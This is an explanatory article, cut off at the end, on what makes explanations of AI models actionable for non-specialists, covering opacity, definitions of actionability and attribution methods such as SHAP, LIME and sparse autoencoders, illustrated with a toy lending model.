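# What makes an explanation of an AI model usable by a non-specialist

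## Opaque networks and the people who must act on them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Much of it concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and many medical image readers. Nobody can tell why a large neural network gave a particular output just by reading the numbers in its file. Yet many of the people who have to act on these outputs are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in machine learning. An explanation is useful to them when it enables them to act better than they would have without it. Researchers call this actionability, which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) grades by how precise the proposed action is and how much evidence supports it.

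### How a network arrives at an output

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers called input features, such as a loan applicant's income or the brightness of each pixel in a scan, and produces one or more numbers, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. It does this through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function that acts as a threshold (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). The result goes to the next layer, which repeats the process.

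*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes an imaginary lender whose model is small enough to follow by hand. The lender knows only whether each applicant is 60 or older and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings, and it has records of 160 past borrowers. The most accurate model predicts the outcome that was more common in the records for each kind of applicant.

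| Aged 60 or over? | Savings of at least $60,000? | Past borrowers who did not repay | Past borrowers who repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Refuse |

The model therefore approves only people who are under 60 and have enough savings. A single neuron can compute this rule. One input is 1 if the applicant has enough savings and 0 if not, and the other is 1 if the applicant is 60 or older and 0 if not. Savings has a weight of +1, age has a weight of −1, and the bias is −0.5. The model approves the loan when the total is above zero. An applicant under 60 with enough savings scores 0.5 and gets the loan. Everyone else scores −0.5 or −1.5 and is refused.

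A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights in a real network. Engineers start with initial weights and feed in examples with known answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error. The engineers then test the network on examples they held back from training. A language model is a very large network trained this way. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It writes an answer by adding one token at a time.

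### Why reading the weights does not help

People can read the one-neuron lender's weights and see that savings count in favour and age counts against. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks when a model stops being readable in this way. Philosophers and computer scientists have blamed the opacity of networks on several properties, including their nonlinearity and the lack of any fixed meaning in their inner parts. Søgaard tests these explanations by adding one of the properties to a readable model and seeing whether the model becomes unreadable. A small decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-then questions, is already nonlinear, and people read it easily. If it had millions of nested questions, nobody could hold it in mind. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model "inference-opaque", meaning that even experts cannot tell by inspecting it why,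 in general, a given input leads to a given output. Trimming the network does not solve the problem, because even methods that remove 19 of every 20 parameters (the weights and biases) with little loss of performance would leave 50,000 in a network that started with a million.

Other researchers focus more on how a network stores what it has learned. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a concept may be spread over many parameters, and a single parameter may contribute to many concepts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the parameters have no obvious division into parts, so a reader does not know where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

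In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many single weights in a language model can be explained. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a second AI model write a short description of those places. A weight passed only if its description also held for new text. In two ordinary language models, 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled weights passed. In two models whose training forced about 98 or 99% of the weights to zero, roughly 10% and 15% of the remaining weights passed. All of these models are small by current standards, and a description of when a weight matters does not by itself explain why a model gave a particular answer.

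Single neurons look more promising than single weights, but experts are now arguing about how understandable they are. The older view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs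 about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These findings are compatible because each neuron may have a fairly clear job while a single output may still depend on far more neurons than a person can take in. Tracing how a model produces an output also takes skill and time. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the internal steps their tools revealed, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Tools have improved since, but such a tracing would still not be a suitable explanation for a loan applicant.

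A second kind of opacity concerns how the network got its weights. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms. Søgaard compares explaining a network through its training data to recalling past patients. This kind of explanation is harder to give. Stein and Raidl argue that training is sensitive to the initial weights and the data, so even people with full access to the process may not understand how it reached its result.

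Human judgement, the alternative to a network, is opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor who, by chance, has only seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. The doctor may now be influenced by eyebrows without knowing it, and no complaints board could find out. But anyone with access to a network can experiment on it by changing one input, running it again and comparing the outputs. Many explanation methods rely on this.

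### One output or the whole model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local from global explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, and their example is a rejected loan application. A global explanation describes the patterns in the model as a whole. For the imaginary lender, the full table is a global explanation, while a letter to one refused applicant would be a local one.

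People can easily mistake an explanation of one decision (a local explanation) for an explanation of the whole model. In the experiment in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants see an applicant called Alex, whom an AI system has turned down with a credit score of 31, and a chart of how much each factor contributed to that score. One question is whether, according to the chart, the rate of on-time payments is the most important factor for all applicants. The chart describes only Alex, so it cannot answer this question. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) observe in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that people outside the field generally ask for local explanations because they suspect that a particular outcome was wrong or unfair.

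Developers also choose whether to build a readable model from the start or explain an unreadable one afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) calls a model's readability transparency. In its strictest form, a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. Explanations produced afterwards are called "post hoc". They include a sentence of text, a highlighted region of an image, a similar past case, or an attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one output.

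Neither a simple type of model nor a post hoc explanation is safe by default. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough factors, can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Post hoc explanations can be plausible (convincing to the reader) without being faithful (true to how the model produced its output). Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often concealed discrimination.

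### Three people with a decision to make

The first person is a loan applicant who is over 60 and has low savings, so the lender refuses them under the third row of the table. Someone else controls a decision about them, which makes them a decision subject. They can change their finances and reapply, correct a mistake in their records, contest the refusal, or try another lender. The law supports some of these options. As Cheon and colleagues summarise it, American lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons", which are meant to help people spot discrimination, fix errors and find recourse, meaning actions they can take to get a better outcome. In the European Union, the right to an explanation under data protection law is meant to help people contest a decision or request human review.

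Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, reduce a loan applicant's needs to two questions: why did this happen, and how could it have come out differently? An extra $1,000 a month in income might have secured the loan, and the applicant may be able to earn it. If the decision depended on gender or ethnicity, the applicant has nothing to change but may well have grounds to contest the decision.

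The second person is a doctor who sees a patient's risk score on a screen. The doctor is an advised decision-maker and has the final say. The doctor can accept the score and treat accordingly, override it, or look further by examining the patient again or ordering a test. Time limits all of these choices, and Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone deciding at the bedside must grasp an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours or days.

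A doctor who uses a medical model may be a non-specialist only in machine learning. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. If the model had been used to decide who needed urgent care, it could have given these patients low priority. A doctor who learns that asthma lowered the risk score has the medical knowledge to recognize the problem, but an engineer may not. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) rejects a single scale from novice to expert. It separates knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the field the data come from, such as medicine or law, and counts lived experience as knowledge too. A patient and a physician are both "end users" of a diagnostic tool, but they need different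 things from it.

The third person asks a language model a question whose answer they cannot check, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. They can accept the answer, ask a follow-up question, look for another source, ask a pharmacist or a lawyer, or ignore it. Expertise changes this situation, since a lawyer asking about the deposit can look up the statute and so isn't in this group, at least for that question. For everyone else, the model's own account of its reasoning is the most obvious thing to rely on, and that account may be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

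### How researchers came to ask who an explanation is for

Researchers were already studying explanation in the 1980s, when they worked on expert systems, programs that applied rules to problems such as diagnosis. Interest slowed, then picked up again in the 2010s along with machine learning. By then many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton argued that it covered several distinct ideas, and that anyone claiming interpretability should define it and, for post hoc explanations, show evidence that the explanation achieves its aim. Doshi-Velez and Kim ranked evaluations by how close they come to actual use, from experts doing their real work, through ordinary people doing simplified tasks, to formal measures that involve no people.

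In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) accused their fellow AI researchers of building explanations for themselves. They checked a reading list compiled for a workshop in the field. Of the 17 papers on the topic, one had based its method on findings from social science, and four had tested their explanations with data on human behaviour. They admit that this was a quick scan of a short list. Miller's follow-up review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, chosen from many, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also explain things in conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the other person believes.

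The habit that Miller and colleagues described has persisted. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with human participants. The search relied on keywords, so it will have missed some studies, and some of the papers were probably not meant for non-specialists. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, more than 90% of the papers would offer no evidence that an explanation helped anyone.

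## What "actionable" means

Researchers use the word "actionable" in at least three ways, which differ in who acts and what the action should achieve.

### Recourse, reliance and research

In the recourse sense, an actionable explanation shows a decision subject how to get a different outcome. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify steps that would change the decision. It adapts this definition from one used to judge leaflets for hospital patients.

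In the reliance sense, an explanation is actionable if it helps someone decide when to accept a model's output and when to override it. A doctor looking at a risk score, for example, usually wants to know whether to follow it, not how to change it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* mentions methods that may reveal when a clinical prediction relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details. A doctor who knew this could give the prediction less weight.

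The same paper focuses mainly on a third sense, which applies to research. A study of a model is actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made and those decisions serve a goal outside interpretability research, such as safety or better performance. The paper grades studies on two scales. Concreteness runs from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions, and validation runs from an untested idea to measured benefits. A project that taught human grandmasters new chess concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero scores high on both. Some proposals for checking scientific models before trusting their predictions are concrete but untested.

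Neither dimension settles who is supposed to act, so *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also asks researchers to name their audience. It lists five.

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy AI | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
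| Experts and practitioners in other fields | Check the model's reasoning; improve their way of working | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust their behaviour | A general reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The doctor fits two of these rows. The refused loan applicant doesn't clearly fit any, because the lender is the one using the model. The paper treats recourse as the subject of an older, related line of research.

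### The listener's decision

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) describe more exactly what these senses have in common in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They start from a conversation in which one person asks why something happened and another answers. The listener has a decision problem, which consists of the actions they could take and how well each would turn out in each possible situation. The listener doesn't know which situation is real. An answer rules some of them out, and a good answer helps the listener choose a better action.

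In the main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby and is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He does not know whether thatch or drought causes fires, and he considers four possibilities equally likely. The table gives the value of each choice to Bob.

| | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Fires need both | Either is enough |
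|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that fires need both a thatched roof and a drought. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are then equally true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. But only the answer about thatch helps Bob. Before he hears either answer, keeping the roof has an average value of −0.5. The answer about thatch lowers this to −1, while the answer about drought raises it to about −0.33, which makes the wrong choice look slightly better. If Bob is more likely to choose an option the better it looks, the answer about drought makes him more likely to keep a dangerous roof.

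Harding and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by comparing how well the listener does with and without it. The difference can be negative, so a true explanation can be worse than none. They also distinguish explaining from recommending. A man who wanted his house to burn down for the insurance money could use the same fact about thatch to decide against replacing his roof.

In the broad sense, an explanation is actionable if it helps someone act better than they would have without it. This sense rests on the same comparison and covers both the applicant and the doctor. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply a similar standard to AI and distinguish how much an explanation could help an ideal reasoner from how much it actually helps people.

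### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Harding and colleagues hold that a "because" has to name a real cause. With AI, that cause may lie in the model or in the part of the world the model describes. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that what an explanation is good for depends on which of these it describes. An account of the model can help someone audit it, but someone who wants to act also needs to know how things in the world affect each other, because changing one often changes others.

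Beckers imagines a bank that grants a loan when an applicant's income plus five times their savings is more than 225,000. Customers with savings of more than 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. A machine learning model trained to predict the bank's decisions could therefore learn to predict approval for anyone with a box. "The model predicted a refusal because you have no box" could then be a faithful explanation, but renting a box would not get anyone a loan.

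Even advice based on real causes can go wrong if it leaves out a condition. Suppose an applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, and falls 25,000 short. If their savings stayed the same, their income would have to rise to just over 100,000. But a higher income also increases savings, so just over 85,000 is enough. An applicant who heard only the lower figure might get the raise, spend the extra savings and be turned down again. Beckers therefore wants explanations to state what the person must leave alone as well as what they should change.

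A cause can be worth knowing even if changing it would not have changed the outcome. Beckers describes an applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved them at any income because their initial deposit was large enough. But their income is also enough by itself, while 200,000 would not be. That matters if they are thinking of spending their savings and taking a lower-paid job. Beckers calls such a factor an "actual cause".

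The analysis assumes a complete and certain causal model of the world, and Beckers admits such models are hard to obtain. For example, a lender may know exactly how its formula works and still not know how a second job would affect an applicant's savings.

### Asking people whether they could act

Singh and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on researchers' intuitions. They reviewed five questionnaires from other fields, including patient education, management research and computer security. From these they drew 22 questions on eight topics and cut them down to seven questions on five topics. A person rates whether the information:

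- is clear and easy to understand
- helps them understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to their circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
- lets them identify at least one feasible action towards the outcome they want
- lets them break an action down into explicit steps.

The researchers then recruited 165 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and split them almost evenly between two studies. The cases concerned either loan decisions or predictions that an employee would resign. The studies used three types of explanation. A prototype describes a typical case from the data. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the output to change. A directive explanation recommends actions that would bring about that change.

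In the first study, participants chose the "more actionable" explanation from each pair. The researchers deliberately left the word undefined. For both loans and resignations, participants chose directive explanations most often, then counterfactual ones, then prototypes.

In the second study, different participants used the seven questions to rate one explanation of each type. They imagined being either the loan applicant or the supervisor of the employee who might leave. Directive explanations scored higher than prototypes on all seven questions for loans and on five for resignations. Directive and counterfactual explanations differed much less. They differed significantly only on understanding the reasons and on explicit steps for loans, and only on explicit steps for resignations.

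The questionnaire's ratings only partly match the choices in the first study, though Singh and colleagues conclude from that match that the questionnaire works. The question closest to their definition, about finding a feasible action, did not separate directive from counterfactual explanations in either setting. One participant suggested this was because most people already have some idea of how to improve a credit score, even though counterfactual explanations may not list any actions.

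The researchers also stress that they measured perceived actionability. Participants imagined their situations, and nobody tried to get a real decision changed. A high score therefore means people believe they could act on an explanation. They might believe the same of a clear, confidently worded explanation that was false.

### Five test cases

Actionability is easy to confuse with other qualities. An explanation is understandable if readers can work out what it means, satisfying if they feel it has answered their question, and trusted if they are willing to rely on it. An explanation can have any of these qualities, or be plausible or faithful, without helping anyone act better.

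An explanation can be actionable even when nobody can change the reason it gives. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that it refused the loan because of their age. The applicant has no recourse in the sense of changing their details and reapplying, but they can still complain of discrimination or try another lender. The explanation is actionable if it leads them to do either when they would otherwise have given up.

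The message "nothing you change will alter this" is a harder case for the recourse definition. It is true for the imaginary lender's applicant who is over 60, since no amount of savings would get them approved. The message identifies no step that would change the decision, but it could keep the applicant from saving for years toward a loan this lender will never give them. On the broader definition it is actionable, as long as the lender keeps using the same model.

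Suppose a radiologist sees a heat map that accurately marks the pixels behind a diagnosis. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that a radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of pixels may not show. If the model highlights the same patch of lung whether it is right or wrong, the radiologist cannot use the map to decide whether to accept or override the diagnosis. The map is faithful but not actionable for this reader, though an engineer checking whether the model uses the lung region at all might find it very useful.

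An empty explanation, such as "We declined your application because it did not meet our lending criteria", is easy to understand and may even satisfy some readers. But it doesn't rule out any possible reason for the refusal, so it doesn't help the applicant decide what to do next. It does harm if it sounds final enough to stop them from asking for the real reason.

In the last case, a false reason happens to help. A lender cites missed payments in a refusal letter, although its model does not use payment records. The applicant checks their credit file, finds a stranger's debt there and has the debt removed. Another lender then approves the loan. The applicant acted better because of the letter, so by the broad definition the false explanation was actionable on this occasion.

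### Whether an actionable explanation must be true

The argument that an explanation need not be true of the model starts from the purpose of explaining. If the purpose is to help people act better, then results are what count, and the applicant with the corrected credit file got a good result. Harding and colleagues require a "because" to name a real cause, but only because knowing causes helps the listener. They measure how good an explanation is by the listener's gain, which a false message can sometimes produce. Many decisions also don't depend on how the model works. A patient who wants to lower their risk of a heart attack needs to know what affects the heart. A perfectly faithful account of the risk model could mislead them, just as the safety deposit box would mislead Beckers's applicant.

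The false letter, however, helped by luck. If the lender sent it to a thousand people, most would search their files for an error that was not there, and some would spend months improving a payment record that the model ignores. A false reason can also hide a true one that the applicant had grounds to contest. And when a lender lets a model make its decisions, whatever the model looks for affects who gets a loan. If Beckers's bank let the model that had learned to look for safety deposit boxes decide, renting a box really would get someone a loan.

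The second argument is stronger for anyone who has to explain many decisions, because they cannot rely on luck. It still allows an explanation to omit or simplify a great deal, as long as the explanation is right about whatever the person's choice depends on. Someone seeking a loan from an automated lender, or a doctor deciding whether to override a score, needs some facts about the model, while a patient worried about their heart may not need any.

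### Understanding without an immediate use

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) objects to judging research by its practical uses alone. It responds to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urges researchers to tie their work to a goal and to a test task that shows whether they are making progress. Bau writes that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass to build a telescope and showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar chance to learn what thinking is. When a reader commented that Galileo had hoped to settle serious questions about the heavens, Bau agreed and added some of that background to the post.

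The two sides are closer than they first appear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows curiosity-driven projects, as long as researchers later check the results on a test task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* responds directly to Bau, saying that research need not be useful immediately and that the field will have more impact if researchers keep track of what their findings make possible.

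Bau's point also applies to people outside research. Someone may ask a chatbot how vaccines work just because they want to know. Harding and colleagues' theory covers this case because its decision problems can be very abstract. When the speaker doesn't know what the listener will need, they model the listener as facing many possible situations and choosing something to change in each. An explanation is good if it would help across those situations, even if none of them ever comes up.

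Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, go further and count changes of mind as actions. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock AI tools for choosing drug doses or placing students in courses. The participants described 60 kinds of action, based on 12 kinds of information. Mental actions, such as comparing the output with what they already knew, came up 2,190 times. Actions in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist, came up 270 times, and actions within the tool 200 times. Mansi and Riedl had already defended this broader definition in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (2023), on the grounds that what people believe shapes what they do. For instance, people decide to stop using a system before they act on that decision.

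Changes of mind matter, but if all of them counted as actions, almost any explanation would be actionable. One doctor in the interviews said of information about the model's variables, "I would trust the application more. I know that's not an active verb." That trust will help the doctor's patients if the application usually recommends the right dose, but it will lead to worse prescriptions if the application is often wrong.

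## How features are extracted from a network and shown to a user

To explain one output, software first computes something from the network, such as a score for each input feature. A designer or another program then turns the result into something a person can read. The form usually depends on the data. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes heat maps for images, highlighted words for text and sets of rules for tables. Users also ask different questions, and no single method answers them all. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" among these questions.

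| Method | What the user sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | An image with some pixels coloured | Which small changes to the input would move the output most? |
| LIME | A short list of weighted factors, or highlighted regions | What simple formula imitates the model near this case? |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | A bar for each input feature | How much did each feature contribute to the gap between this output and a reference output? |
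| Integrated gradients | A heat map or bars | The same question, for models whose output changes smoothly |
| Similar examples and prototypes | Past or typical cases | Which known cases does this one resemble? |
| Concept methods | Named concepts with scores | Does this concept affect the output? |
| Labelled internal features | Short labels for patterns inside the network | Which patterns were active? |
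| Descriptions of activations | A sentence or paragraph | What information did the network hold at this point? |

### Gradient heat maps

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number changes slightly. For an image, the software picks one output, such as the probability of "bedroom", computes its gradient for every pixel, and colours the pixels with the largest gradients. If the pixels showing a bed are coloured, the output is sensitive to the bed.

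This technique dates from 2013. A 2016 version called Grad-CAM works on networks that scan an image with many small filters. Each filter produces a grid of activations (the numbers that neurons output for a given input), which shows where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM uses gradients to give each grid in the last layer of filters a weight, then adds the weighted grids together into one coarse map. It remains a common starting point for work on images. For example, *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) uses Grad-CAM's weights to rank what a network picks out at each layer.

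Gradients can miss a feature that matters. Suppose the imaginary lender's neuron gives a probability of approval instead of a yes or no. If its total is t, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−10t)), an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply around zero and is almost flat elsewhere. The applicant who is over 60 with low savings has a total of −1.5, where the gradient is about 0.000003 for savings and −0.000003 for age. A heat map of these values would make both features look unimportant, although together they caused the refusal. Researchers call this problem saturation.

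### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding parts of an image or changing entries on a form, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. LIME shows the user the weights of this simple model, which is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the real one near a single case.

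The lender's applicant has only four versions: the original, one with the age changed, one with the savings changed, and one with both changed. The model approves only the last. If each change halves a version's importance in the fit, the best-fitting weighted sum gives each change a score of +1/3. If all four versions count equally, each change scores +1/2. The scores therefore depend on a setting that the user never sees. A weighted sum also cannot express a rule that requires two things at once, so the scores wrongly suggest that either change alone would help somewhat.

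### Shapley values and SHAP

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies his method to a model by treating the input features as players and its output as the winnings.

The calculation needs a baseline, which is a case to compare against. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant who is under 60 and has high savings. The refused applicant is over 60 and has low savings. The software goes through every possible set of features. Each set is called a coalition. For each coalition, the software gives the features in it the refused applicant's values, leaves the rest at their baseline values, and runs the model. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

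| Coalition | Case the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Under 60, high savings | 1 |
| Age only | 60 or over, high savings | 0 |
| Savings only | Under 60, low savings | 0 |
| Age and savings | 60 or over, low savings | 0 |

A feature's contribution is the change in the model's output when the feature is added to a set of other features. That change depends on the order in which features are added, so Shapley's method averages it over all orders.

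| Order of joining | Change due to age | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then savings | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Savings, then age | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The two scores add up to −1, the difference between the refusal and the baseline approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The applicant would see two bars of equal length, both pointing towards refusal.

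Two features have four coalitions, but 20 features have more than a million, so SHAP programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions or use shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, instead of a single approved applicant. The imaginary lender's model would approve 40 of its 160 past borrowers, so its average output is 0.25. Against that average, age and savings each receive −1/8. The change of baseline matters more for a refused applicant who is under 60 with low savings. Compared with the approved applicant, that person's age scores 0 and their savings −1. Compared with past borrowers, their age scores +1/8 and their savings −3/8. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, so if a bar chart doesn't name its baseline, the reader has to guess what the scores are measured against.

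### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Their method also starts from a baseline, often a completely black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, measures the gradient all along the way and adds up the results. For input feature j, the score is:

**score of j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ gⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα**

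Here x is the real input, b is the baseline and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to feature j. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the line from b to x, and the formula multiplies it by the change in feature j between them.

For the refused applicant, the line starts at the approved baseline, where the neuron's total is 0.5, and ends at −1.5. The total passes through zero a quarter of the way along, where the curve is steep and the gradients are large. Age and savings each get a score of about −0.497. The scores add up to −0.993, which is the change in the probability of approval. With a steeper curve, they would be even closer to the Shapley values of −1/2. However, the calculation uses inputs that no real person could have. At the steepest point the age input is 0.25, but this input only records whether a person is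 60, so its real values are 0 and 1.

Medical researchers in particular still use SHAP and integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues cite uses in clinical trials, intensive care alerts, and cancer diagnosis and prognosis. In the clinical trial study, researchers wanted to know which patient entry requirements they could drop. They took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a requirement had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unreliable in general.

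### Similar cases and prototypes

Some explanations show other cases instead of scores. In a common version, the software records the activations in one of the network's last layers for every past case, then finds the past cases whose activations are closest to the new case's. The imaginary lender could simply look at the applicant's row in its table, which contains 30 past borrowers, 20 of whom did not repay.

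Some networks store prototypes, or typical cases, during training and compute each output from the input's similarity to them. The comparison the user sees is therefore part of how the network reached its output. A nearest-case search, by contrast, runs after the network has produced its output.

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change without a particular training example. Developers use them to find bad data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites a 2025 robotics project that used them to identify harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

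A past case is easy for a non-specialist to look at, but it usually comes without an explanation of why the network matched it to the new one. For example, a radiologist who sees three earlier scans next to a new one may notice the same shadow in all four, but the network may have matched them because they came from the same scanner.

### Translating a result into the user's terms

An applicant already knows what "age" and "savings" mean, but a radiologist has to translate pixels into terms such as fluid or an enlarged heart. That translation can lose information or add information that wasn't in the pixels.

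A heat map shows only a position. Suppose one highlights the bottom edge of a lung. A radiologist who knows that fluid collects there concludes that the model detected fluid, but the model may have responded to a tube that another doctor had inserted to drain the fluid. The radiologist cannot tell from the map which is right. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a cat's nose, where the network could be using the nose, the texture of the fur or the whiskers.

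One attempt to describe a network's features in words relies on people to supply them. Software first groups filters that respond to the same region of an image. Players of an online game see only that region and guess what the whole image shows. They can reveal more of the image up to five times. After guessing, they type in the features that helped them. A label loses 0.1 points for each reveal the player used, and it counts for a quarter as much if every player who gave it guessed wrong.

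The researchers hid the rest of the image because people who can see an entire football pitch may label a patch of grass "soccer field", which adds information that the patch does not contain. Even a careful label records what helped a player recognise the object, but the network may have used something else in the same patch. For medical scans, the players would also need to be radiologists, since other people lack the vocabulary.

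### Concepts that people choose in advance

Concept methods start with a concept that people have chosen and test whether it affects the network's output. The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from 2017. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, researchers collect images with stripes and images without them. They record the network's activations for both sets and find the direction, called the concept vector, that best separates the two. They then check whether moving a zebra image's activations slightly in that direction raises the "zebra" output, and report how often it does across many zebra images.

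A radiologist could use the same procedure to test whether "fluid around the lung" affects a model's predictions of heart failure. The result describes the model's behaviour across many scans, so it would not explain one patient's score. The result also depends on the sample images. If every scan with fluid came from one hospital, the vector labelled "fluid" might represent that hospital's equipment instead.

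A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of concepts that people have defined, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, and then computes its output from those estimates alone. A radiologist can read the list, correct an estimate and see how the output changes. This design needs no separate step to translate the model's features into human terms, but someone has to label training scans with every concept, and the model can lose useful information that is not on the list.

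### Labelling what is inside the network

Researchers can also look for patterns without choosing them in advance. An internal feature is a pattern inside a network that responds to something recognisable, such as a name or a topic. Single neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model.

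A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few parts:

**activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …**

Each d is a fixed pattern from a large dictionary, and each s is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so most of the strengths are zero. The patterns come without names, and another language model usually writes the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one such procedure:

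1. Run the network on 50,000 short pieces of web text and record how strongly the feature responds to each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 pieces with the strongest responses, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask what the feature responds to. The answer becomes the label.
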